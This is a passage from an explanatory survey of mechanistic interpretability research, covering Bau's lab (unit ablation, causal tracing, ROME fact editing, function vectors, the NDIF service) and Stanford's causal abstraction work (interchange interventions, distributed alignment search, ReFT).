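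They also checked the labels with human raters, using only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had few words for the simple patterns there. Like a probe, the method can find only concepts that someone has already labelled.

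It isn't obvious that single neurons should mean anything. A layer with 256 units represents each position as a point in a 256-dimensional space, and the units are just the axes of that space. Earlier research had found random combinations of neurons as easy to interpret as the neurons themselves, in which case labelling neurons would be rather arbitrary. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information. If $f$ is the network up to that layer and $g$ is the rest, a network that rotates back before continuing gives exactly the same output:

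$$g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Yet the rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. So this network's neurons line up with human concepts far better than random directions do. The test doesn't rule out that a search could find other directions that line up even better.

### Removing units and turning them on

A unit that responds to snow may still play no part in recognising ski resorts, and researchers disagreed about whether such units matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

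In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied how removing units from a classifier damaged its performance on one class at a time. The classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and they removed units from the 512 in its last convolutional layer by setting their output to zero. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

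| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Performance on this class depends almost entirely on 20 units, and the same holds on average for the other classes. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on new ones, so the units didn't just happen to look important on the images used to choose them. The last column may also explain the earlier disagreement, since removing the 20 units severely reduces performance on one class but barely changes the overall figure.

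The second half of the study used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns from unlabeled photographs, to produce pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows that would have stood behind the trees. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so these units can't be the whole mechanism for drawing trees.

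Forcing 20 "door" units on over a building made the generator add a door that suited the building's size and style, but forcing them on in the sky or over a tree almost never produced one. Predictions about what a unit does therefore have to take the surrounding image into account.

### Causal tracing: where a fact comes from

Writing something new into a network is harder than removing a part of it. Bau and colleagues at MIT first did so with image generators in 2020, by treating a layer's weights as a memory and overwriting an entry. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To find which layer to edit, they developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching.

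Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The procedure runs the model three times:

1. The clean run processes the prompt normally and saves all the activations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of such vectors, so the model mostly loses track of which landmark it is dealing with.
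3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, but at one token and one layer puts back the clean vector.

If $P_*$ is the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of a vector $h$ is how much restoring it helps:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_*(\text{Seattle})$$

This is causal mediation analysis again, with a difference of probabilities in place of Vig and colleagues' ratio.

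Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as one would expect, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

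They then restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Next, they restored a clean vector but held the feed-forward layers at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had hardly any effect, so their effect must pass through the feed-forward layers above them. Holding attention to its corrupted values did not cause a similar drop.

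This led the researchers to propose that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The claim about feed-forward layers agrees with Geva's earlier account, though her later work also found some facts in attention heads.

### ROME: rewriting the fact

A feed-forward layer ends with a matrix $W$ that turns its neurons' activations into the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the whole pattern of activations as a key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value stored under it. (In Geva's version, each neuron has its own key.) To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, one has to find the tower's key, find a value that means "in Rome", and change $W$ so that it maps the key to that value.

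The key $k_*$ is the average of the neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, taken over 50 runs of the model in which a different short random text precedes the name.

To find the value, the method searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes "Rome" as likely as possible when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

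**The update.** Change the weights to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which activations tend to occur together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Among all the changes to $W$ that store the new fact exactly, this one disturbs the existing memories least, in the sense of squared error.

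Multiplying $\hat W$ by a key $k$ shows why it works:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the tower's own key, so the output is exactly $v_*$, and it is close to 0 for a key that has little in common with the tower's. If the fraction is 0.02 for the Louvre, for example, the Louvre's value moves by 2% of the change made to the tower's. The matrix $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to whatever most keys share, so ordinary overlap between subjects doesn't spread the edit to other subjects.

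The Eiffel Tower edit became the lab's best-known example. Bau reports that after a small change to GPT-J's weights, the model applied the tower's new location in very different contexts instead of only repeating the edited sentence. Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL to encode the false claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and the model then wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician". The edit didn't change how the model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it had already mistaken for an astronomer. Two rival editing methods made it describe Millikan as a medical scientist.

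One successful edit could be luck, so the researchers built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign a low probability. Each comes with rephrased prompts, to test whether the edit generalises, and with prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, to test whether the edit is specific. For an edit about the Eiffel Tower, a similar subject would be another landmark in Paris. The table below shows results on 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the third shows how often the old answer is still more probable for similar subjects.

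| Method | The edited statement | Rephrased | Similar subjects unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a second network proposes the edit) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Nearly all the methods look perfect in the first column, so testing the lab's principle requires the other two. Further training also changed the answer for many neighbours. When the weight changes were limited, the model often learned little more than the wording.

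Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, near the peak in tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts. The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a fact is stored where it can be edited. The lab's later paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a network of a different design, cites a finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that the places identified by patching aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

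ROME changes only one fact at a time, though a successor, MEMIT, handles many. ROME also works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME-edited models with text from models given limited further training. They found the ROME text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

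### Function vectors: a task as a thing the model can pass around

Like the Tel Aviv researchers who studied task vectors, Eric Todd and colleagues at Northeastern wanted to know how a model represents a task it has learned from examples, such as giving opposites after "hot → cold, big → small". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), they asked whether the model represents the task separately from the words in the examples, much as a programmer can pass one function to another as data. They built a vector for the task from particular attention heads.

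First, they run the model on many prompts for the same task and average each head's output at the last token. Next, they shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot → small, big → cold") so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Into these spoiled prompts they patch the average output of one head at a time, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. Finally they take the small set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads that help most across tasks and add up their averages $\bar a$ for task $t$:

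$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_{h,t}$$

This sum is the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt without examples makes the model carry out the task. According to Bau, this works even in very different settings, such as ordinary prose.

A sceptic could reply that the vector is only word arithmetic. In older word-vector models, the step from "France" to "Paris" was roughly the same as the step from "Italy" to "Rome", so adding one fixed offset to a country gave its capital. Opposites show that this can't be the general explanation. A fixed offset $d$ would have to satisfy both

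$$\text{hot} + d = \text{cold} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cold} + d = \text{hot}$$

which gives $2d = 0$, so the offset would do nothing at all.

Function vectors partly encode the words that are possible answers, such as city names, but raising the scores of those words does not seem to fully explain their effect. If it did, adding the vector just before the output should work as well as adding it earlier. Todd and colleagues found that the effect falls to almost nothing when the vector is added in the late layers. The drop is sharpest in the largest models, where the vector also has the strongest effect in earlier layers. Later layers evidently have to process the vector, and the researchers concluded that function vectors are "references to functions".

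These vectors can be combined to some extent, as functions can. For instance, one could take the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtract "copy the first item" and add "copy the last item". The result should make the model name the capital of the last country.

More recent results support the idea that reading a vector differs from using it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares function vectors with the logit lens on a dozen tasks. For naming a word's first letter in Google's Gemma 2, steering with the vector scored 1.00 and the logit lens only 0.08. For reversing the sentiment of a text, steering scored 0.36 and the lens 1.00. Steering results also varied by task in the base version of Mistral, from 0.88 on opposites to 0.06 on capitalising a word.

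### From single facts to procedures

Since 2023 the lab has applied the same approach to larger questions, which Bau summarises on the lab's project pages. Some of this work uses other units, such as the learned features in one study of circuits, but most still deals with vectors and attention heads.

Evan Hernandez and colleagues studied how complicated a model's step from a subject to its attribute is, such as from a musician to the instrument that person plays. For a given relation, a single linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, can often replace the many nonlinear layers between the subject's vector $s$ and the attribute's vector $o$. The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian, which lists how much each number in $o$ changes when one slightly changes each number in $s$, and a single example of the relation can be enough to compute it. The researchers tested more than 40 relations to see which ones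 the formula fits. Where it works, the attribute was probably already in the subject's vector, as one would expect from Geva's account of enrichment.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how fine-tuning improves a model's ability to track entities, such as which object is in which box. They found that the same circuit performed the task before and after fine-tuning. When they patched activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, the original got better at the task, so the two models must encode the information in compatible ways.

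Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. One kind copies token by token, and the other copies the meaning of whole words. The two work together when a model repeats ordinary text. The second kind is also used in translation, which has to preserve the meaning but not the tokens.

Three papers at the ICLR conference in 2026 describe procedures that resemble parts of a computer program. Arnab Sen Sharma and colleagues studied requests such as "find the fruit in this list". Certain attention heads, which they call filter heads, encode the condition ("is a fruit") in the vector that determines where the head attends. Moving that encoding to another prompt applies the same condition to a new list, even in another language or format. If the question comes before the list, the model can instead mark each item as it processes it.

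The second paper, by Prakash and colleagues with Belinkov and Atticus Geiger, studies questions about stories in which characters have different information, so the right answer depends on what one character believes. The model attaches identifiers to each combination of character, object and state. It then uses attention for two "lookbacks", one to find which state the question concerns and another to fetch the answer. If the story specifies who could see whom, the model uses that information too. In the third paper, Todd and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each token is a variable with no fixed meaning, so a model can work out what a token stands for only from its relations to the other tokens. These models developed symbolic rules, whereas models that calculate with ordinary numbers tend to use geometric representations.

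### A shared machine for experiments on large models

GPT-2 XL fits on a single computer, but the largest open models don't, and few university labs can afford the hardware to run them. Commercial services run large models for a fee, but return only the output. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with Bau as director. Researchers send their experiments to shared copies of the models instead of running their own, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois provides the computing power.

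Researchers write these experiments with NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe both systems. Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the patching experiment with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters:

1. The researcher writes a few lines on a laptop: save the vector at this layer and token in the first prompt, put it in the same layer of the second, and keep the final scores.
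2. NNsight doesn't execute these lines at once. It turns them into an "intervention graph", a list of operations with the points in the model where each one belongs, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF has already loaded the model across several processors. It runs the prompts and carries out the researcher's operations in between the model's own.
4. Only the values that the researcher marked for saving travel back to the laptop.

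NDIF keeps the model in memory and lets several people use it at once. On an ordinary cluster, each researcher would first have to load the weights, which takes longer for larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' machines. The two were about equally fast at producing text, but NDIF was much faster for interventions because it transfers less data.

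Researchers can't use NDIF to look inside closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, because their owners don't release the weights. But much research hasn't kept up even with open models. In *NDIF*, an abstract for neuroscientists, the team surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between the models people usually study and the leading models.

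The service is now free to researchers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations, and lists an image generator as well as language models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European version, a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany that accepts the same NNsight code. Sixteen researchers tried the cluster in a pilot.

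Bau has also used NDIF's tools to start shared projects. One is ARBOR, in which anyone can join public discussions about how reasoning models work. Bau argues in Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models* that without it, separate labs examine the internals of each new model and repeat the same basic work. Another is Aletheia's Quest, a contest in detecting when an AI is lying, which NDIF runs with Cadenza Labs. The lab's own papers from 2026, listed in Bau's *Publications*, extend the search for mechanisms to models that describe images and models that predict how proteins fold.

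## Stanford: an explanation is a causal model that the network implements

When Bau's lab edits a fact, it predicts which answers will change and which will stay the same. A group at Stanford University requires a more complete explanation. Its members first write down a simple algorithm, then swap the network's internal states between inputs. They accept the algorithm as an explanation only if it predicts the network's outputs after these swaps. They call the underlying theory causal abstraction.

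Atticus Geiger began the work as a doctoral student with the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard. The cognitive scientist Noah Goodman and students such as Zhengxuan Wu joined later.

### Where the idea came from

The group took its first algorithms from formal semantics, the part of linguistics that describes meaning with logical rules. One such rule is that negation reverses entailment. Dancing is a kind of moving, so "she is dancing" entails "she is moving", but "she isn't moving" entails "she isn't dancing". Icard had published on the logic of such inferences before the group turned to neural networks. The negation rule is short enough to write as a program, so researchers can ask whether a network that gives the right answers also follows it.

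The group's view of explanation comes from the philosophy of causation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) follow James Woodward, for whom a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to the outcome. They borrow Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that the crimson caused this, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Likewise, many differences between activations don't affect a network's answer, and a good explanation leaves them out.

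Two further ideas made this testable. In 2017, Icard pointed out that a program can be read as a causal model, because you can change a variable partway through and let the program finish. In 2019, the computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern worked out when one causal model counts as an abstraction of a more detailed one. Researchers have used such theories to study weather, epidemics, brains and neural networks.

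### One addition problem, described twice

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and, given 17 + 25, answers 42. We suspect that it adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, then combines the results.

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. Our hypothesis has two intermediate variables, the ones-digit sum $S$ and the tens-digit sum $T$, and an answer $O$:

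$$S = x_1 + y_1 \qquad T = x_{10} + y_{10} \qquad O = 10\,T + S$$

For 17 + 25, $S$ is 12 and $T$ is 3, which gives 42. The network is a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, and its weights determine the mechanisms.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its mechanism would have computed. Everything that depends on it changes accordingly. If we set $S$ to 9 while the model processes 17 + 25, the answer becomes 39.

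An alignment specifies where in the network each variable of the simple model is supposed to be. It assigns $S$ to one group of activations and $T$ to another, and includes a translation $\tau$ from the values of those activations to the values of $S$ and $T$. It may leave many activations unassigned.

In an interchange intervention, we set a variable to the value it takes on a second input. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, where $S$ is 7 and $T$ is 7:

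- Swapping the source's ones-digit sum into the base should give 10 × 3 + 7 = 37.
- Swapping in its tens-digit sum should give 10 × 7 + 12 = 82.

We then do the same to the network by patching the activations assigned to $S$ from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, and see whether it answers 37. Unlike in ordinary activation patching, we predict an exact answer, not just a shift towards 77, the answer to the source problem. Neither problem has the answer 37, so that output would be hard to explain if the network didn't combine the two sums in roughly this way.

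The simple model $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate first and then intervene on the simple model.

Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same two problems to test a different hypothesis, in which the intermediate variable is the carry. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so swapping the second problem's carry into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Both algorithms always add correctly, so only the swaps can distinguish them.

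### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree. For $n$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, and a place $A$ in the network that we have assigned to $S$:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,\,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{A \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

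The term in brackets counts as 1 if the two answers agree after the swap and as 0 otherwise. Suppose we test two places in the network as possible locations of the ones-digit sum:

| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Network, swap at place A | Network, swap at place B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 37 | 37 | 47 |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 82 | 82 | 72 |
| 28 + 36 | 17 + 25 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
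| 52 + 16 | 30 + 47 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 61 + 12 | 28 + 36 | 84 | 85 | 74 |
| **IIA (invented trials)** | | | **4/5 = 80%** | **2/5 = 40%** |

Place A fits the hypothesis fairly well. Place B fails whenever one problem needs a carry and the other doesn't, and it is always off by exactly ten. It seems to hold only the last digit of the sum, with the carry stored elsewhere. So we can use the failures to come up with a better causal model and test it in the same way.

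IIA can be low even when the network gets every ordinary problem right, so the group's post for the Stanford AI Lab describes IIA as a stricter test than accuracy. The network may have found a good solution that doesn't follow the algorithm, which matters if someone is relying on the network to follow the algorithm on unfamiliar inputs.

### Negation and quantifiers in BERT

The first experiments were on natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence entails another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". In 1,202 of the pairs, that word is in the scope of "not". A version of BERT trained on a standard dataset was right on 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of those with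 it, so it was evidently ignoring the "not". After training on some of the negated pairs, it was right on 90% of negated pairs whose words it hadn't seen negated.

The researchers wanted to know whether BERT now followed the rule. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two words is more general. The algorithm reverses the result if the sentences contain "not". They considered 36 places in BERT where this variable might be (three tokens at each of 12 layers). Probes could read the variable at 34 of them, so probing hardly narrowed the search.

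They then chose the most promising place, in the third layer at the changed word of the second sentence, and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. Using a stricter measure than IIA, they looked for sets of examples in which every swap between any two members gave the predicted answer, and found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. That rules out chance, but even the largest set contains less than 4% of the data. Larger sets may exist, since they fully tested only one place and used a quick search that could miss them.

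*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected these experiments to Beckers and Halpern's theory and used harder sentences, such as the contradictory pair "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm for these sentences works up a tree, comparing the words, then the phrases they form, and finally the whole sentences. BERT scored 88.5% on a test designed to require generalisation, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network.

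To find out whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network got right and swapped activations between all million ordered pairs, for each type of phrase and each candidate place. For almost every phrase type, they found a substantial set of examples on which BERT matched the algorithm, and much smaller sets for the recurrent network. The relation between the two objects ("bread" and "stale bread", say) fitted best in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's adjective. Probes again detected this information almost everywhere, even after Hewitt and Liang's correction for what a probe can memorise, while swaps worked in only a few places.

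Each of these tests used a simplified algorithm with a single intermediate variable. The results are good evidence that BERT computes and uses relations between phrases, but weaker evidence that it combines them in the tree's order.

### Distributed alignment search

These early experiments swapped whole vectors, and others swapped groups of neurons. Both can fail even if the hypothesis is right. Suppose our addition network stores $T$ and $S$ in two neurons, but mixes them:

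$$n_1 = 0.8\,T - 0.6\,S \qquad n_2 = 0.6\,T + 0.8\,S$$

No information is lost, and later layers can easily recover both sums. But neither neuron holds either of them on its own, so swapping one neuron gives nonsense:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $T$ | $S$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 17 + 25 | −4.8 | 11.4 | 3 | 12 | 42 |
| Source, 30 + 47 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 7 | 7 | 77 |
| Base with neuron 2 from the source | −4.8 | 9.8 | 2.04 | 10.72 | 31.12 |
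| Base with the $S$ direction from the source | −1.8 | 7.4 | 3 | 7 | 37 |

To get 37, we have to rotate the axes until one lines up with $S$, swap the value along that axis, and rotate back. Both neurons end up with values they had in neither run.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn this rotation, called distributed alignment search (DAS). If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the network's vectors for the base and the source, and $R$ is the rotation, the new vector is

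$$h' = R^{-1}\big(\text{Proj}_0(R\,h_b) + \text{Proj}_1(R\,h_s)\big)$$

$\text{Proj}_1$ keeps the rotated axes assigned to the variable, and $\text{Proj}_0$ keeps the others. With several variables, each has its own axes and can have its own source.

To find $R$, the method starts from a random rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{h \leftarrow h'}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

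CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the answer the causal model predicts. For our pair of problems, training adjusts the rotation to make 37 more likely after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed, so the search can look for structure in the network but can't add any.

The researchers first tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. With DAS, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons that a brute-force search found.

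They then returned to BERT and negation. DAS found a perfect fit there too, with 256 directions for the relation between the two words and 256 more for the presence of "not". But they could split the first set of directions into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second, with an IIA of up to 98%. So those directions stored the two words, not a judgement that "flowers" is narrower than "plants". In the small network, they could not break the "same or different" variable down into the identity of an object. This seems an important qualification to the 2020 result, because an algorithm can predict the result of every swap of a variable even when the network stores something more basic at that place and computes the variable afterwards.

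The search can also succeed for the wrong reasons. DAS failed on small networks with random weights, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, it could partly control the output by exploiting accidental structure. Makelov and colleagues, and later Sutter and colleagues, have developed this kind of worry into general objections. Using a rotation limits the problem somewhat, but some later work drops that restriction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation.

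### Alpaca judges a price

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model that they hadn't trained for the task. Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that follows instructions. The researchers gave it a price and asked it to say yes only if the price was within a certain range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

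They wrote four algorithms that solve the task. Two check the price against the limits. The third compares the price's distance from the middle of the range with half the range's width. The fourth stores the two limits as a single unit and uses it only at the final step. Suppose the base price is 9.50, which is too high, and the source price is 3.50. If Alpaca checks both limits separately, then swapping in the source's value for "below the upper limit" should change the answer from no to yes.

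Earlier versions of DAS required the researcher to guess how many directions a variable needs. Wu and colleagues made this number learnable as well, and called the result Boundless DAS. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, at each token from the price onwards. The best results were:

| Hypothesis | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Checks the lower limit, then works out the rest | 0.90 |
| Checks both limits separately | 0.86 |
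| Measures the distance from the middle | 0.70 |
| Stores the range as one unit | 0.72 |

The first two are compatible, since the first leaves checking the upper limit to the final step. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the vector's dimensions. The results of the checks appeared around layer 10, shortly after the price, and the model later copied them to the last token.

A rotation matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million entries, which gives the search a lot of freedom. With a random rotation, the IIA of the two-limit hypothesis at one of the best places fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so most of the fit came from the search. Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a copy of LLaMA with random weights, which couldn't do the task. This copy still reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66). A score of around 0.7 is therefore weak evidence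 on this task, and the two losing hypotheses didn't score much higher.

The transfer of the alignments is more convincing evidence. The researchers learned a rotation for the range from 5.49 to 8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range from 2.51 to 5.51, where the IIA was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original range. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the two-limit score only from 0.86 to 0.83. On the random network, the score fell to zero in all these tests.

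The experiment compares only the algorithms that someone thought of. Wu and colleagues note that a perfect score would establish a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, and that a low score wouldn't prove the structure is absent. The network might store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate.

### Training a network to fit, and steering it

DAS looks for an alignment in a fixed network. In interchange intervention training, the researcher instead decides in advance where each variable should be and trains the network's weights until the swaps work. In our example, we would pick some neurons for the ones-digit sum, give them their values from 30 + 47 while the network processes 17 + 25, and train the network to answer 37. We would also keep training it on ordinary sums.

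The experiments on quantifiers suggested one use for this. BERT got about 90% of those examples right but represented the relations between phrases only partially, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed teaching it the full representation, in the hope that it would then solve the task perfectly. The causal model can also be another neural network. In distillation, a small language model learns to imitate a large one, and according to the Stanford AI Lab post, adding swaps to this process improved the small model's word predictions and its scores on standard language tests. However, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that nobody had yet built a leading model around such methods.

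Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the swap into a way of adapting a model to a new task. If $R_1$ contains only the rows of the rotation that belong to one variable, a DAS swap is the same as

$$h' = h_b + R_1^\top\,(R_1 h_s - R_1 h_b)$$

The main version of ReFT replaces the source's value, $R_1 h_s$, with a learned one:

$$h' = h + R_1^\top\,(W h + b - R_1 h)$$

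ReFT no longer uses a second input. Training finds a few directions and the values to write there, given by $W$ and the constant vector $b$, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The researcher needs to apply the edit at only a few places. The method follows naturally from the theory, since anyone who knows where a variable is can set it. But ReFT doesn't require a causal model of the task, so its success on a task tells us little about how the original model worked. AxBench, a later test of steering methods, includes ReFT.

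### A common language, and degrees of faithfulness

In the 2025 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Geiger and colleagues claim that causal abstraction can serve as a theoretical foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability. They describe activation patching, causal mediation analysis, causal tracing, circuit analysis, concept removal, sparse autoencoders, DAS and steering as ways of relating a network to a simpler causal model.

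The simpler model is often very small. In causal mediation analysis, it is a chain of input, mediator and output. When researchers remove a concept, as in amnesic probing, the middle variable records only whether they removed it. Such an experiment can show, for example, that the network uses part-of-speech information, but not how, because the causal model has no variable for the part of speech.

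An ordinary intervention overwrites a neuron completely, whereas DAS swaps a direction, which changes only part of each neuron's value. To cover DAS, the paper extends the theory to allow interventions that take a variable's old mechanism and return a new one. It counts a set of features as separable if interventions on them behave like ordinary ones, meaning that the order doesn't matter when we change two different features, and only the second change counts when we change the same feature twice. Features don't have to be directions for this to hold, so the theory doesn't depend on networks representing everything linearly.

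A sparse autoencoder fits the theory only approximately, because it never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Steering fits in a weaker sense, because it can push activations to values that no input would produce. Steering may then show how to control a network without showing how the network normally reasons.

The definitions are very general, so the number of methods that fit them is less impressive than it may sound. They are useful in practice because researchers have to state which causal model they are testing and with which interventions. This makes it easier to see when two methods with different names test the same thing.

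The paper also defines faithfulness as a matter of degree:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{N}_i),\ \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\omega(i)$ is the intervention on the simple model that corresponds to $i$. The researcher chooses how to measure the similarity of two outcomes (Sim), how often each intervention comes up ($P$), and how to combine the results ($\mathbb{S}$). IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average. $\mathbb{S}$ could also be the worst case, which Beckers and colleagues used in 2019. Place A in our addition network would then score 0 instead of 80%, because it failed once. An average may be fine for studying how a network adds, but someone who needs a guarantee for a safety-critical system would want the worst case, at least over the inputs that matter.

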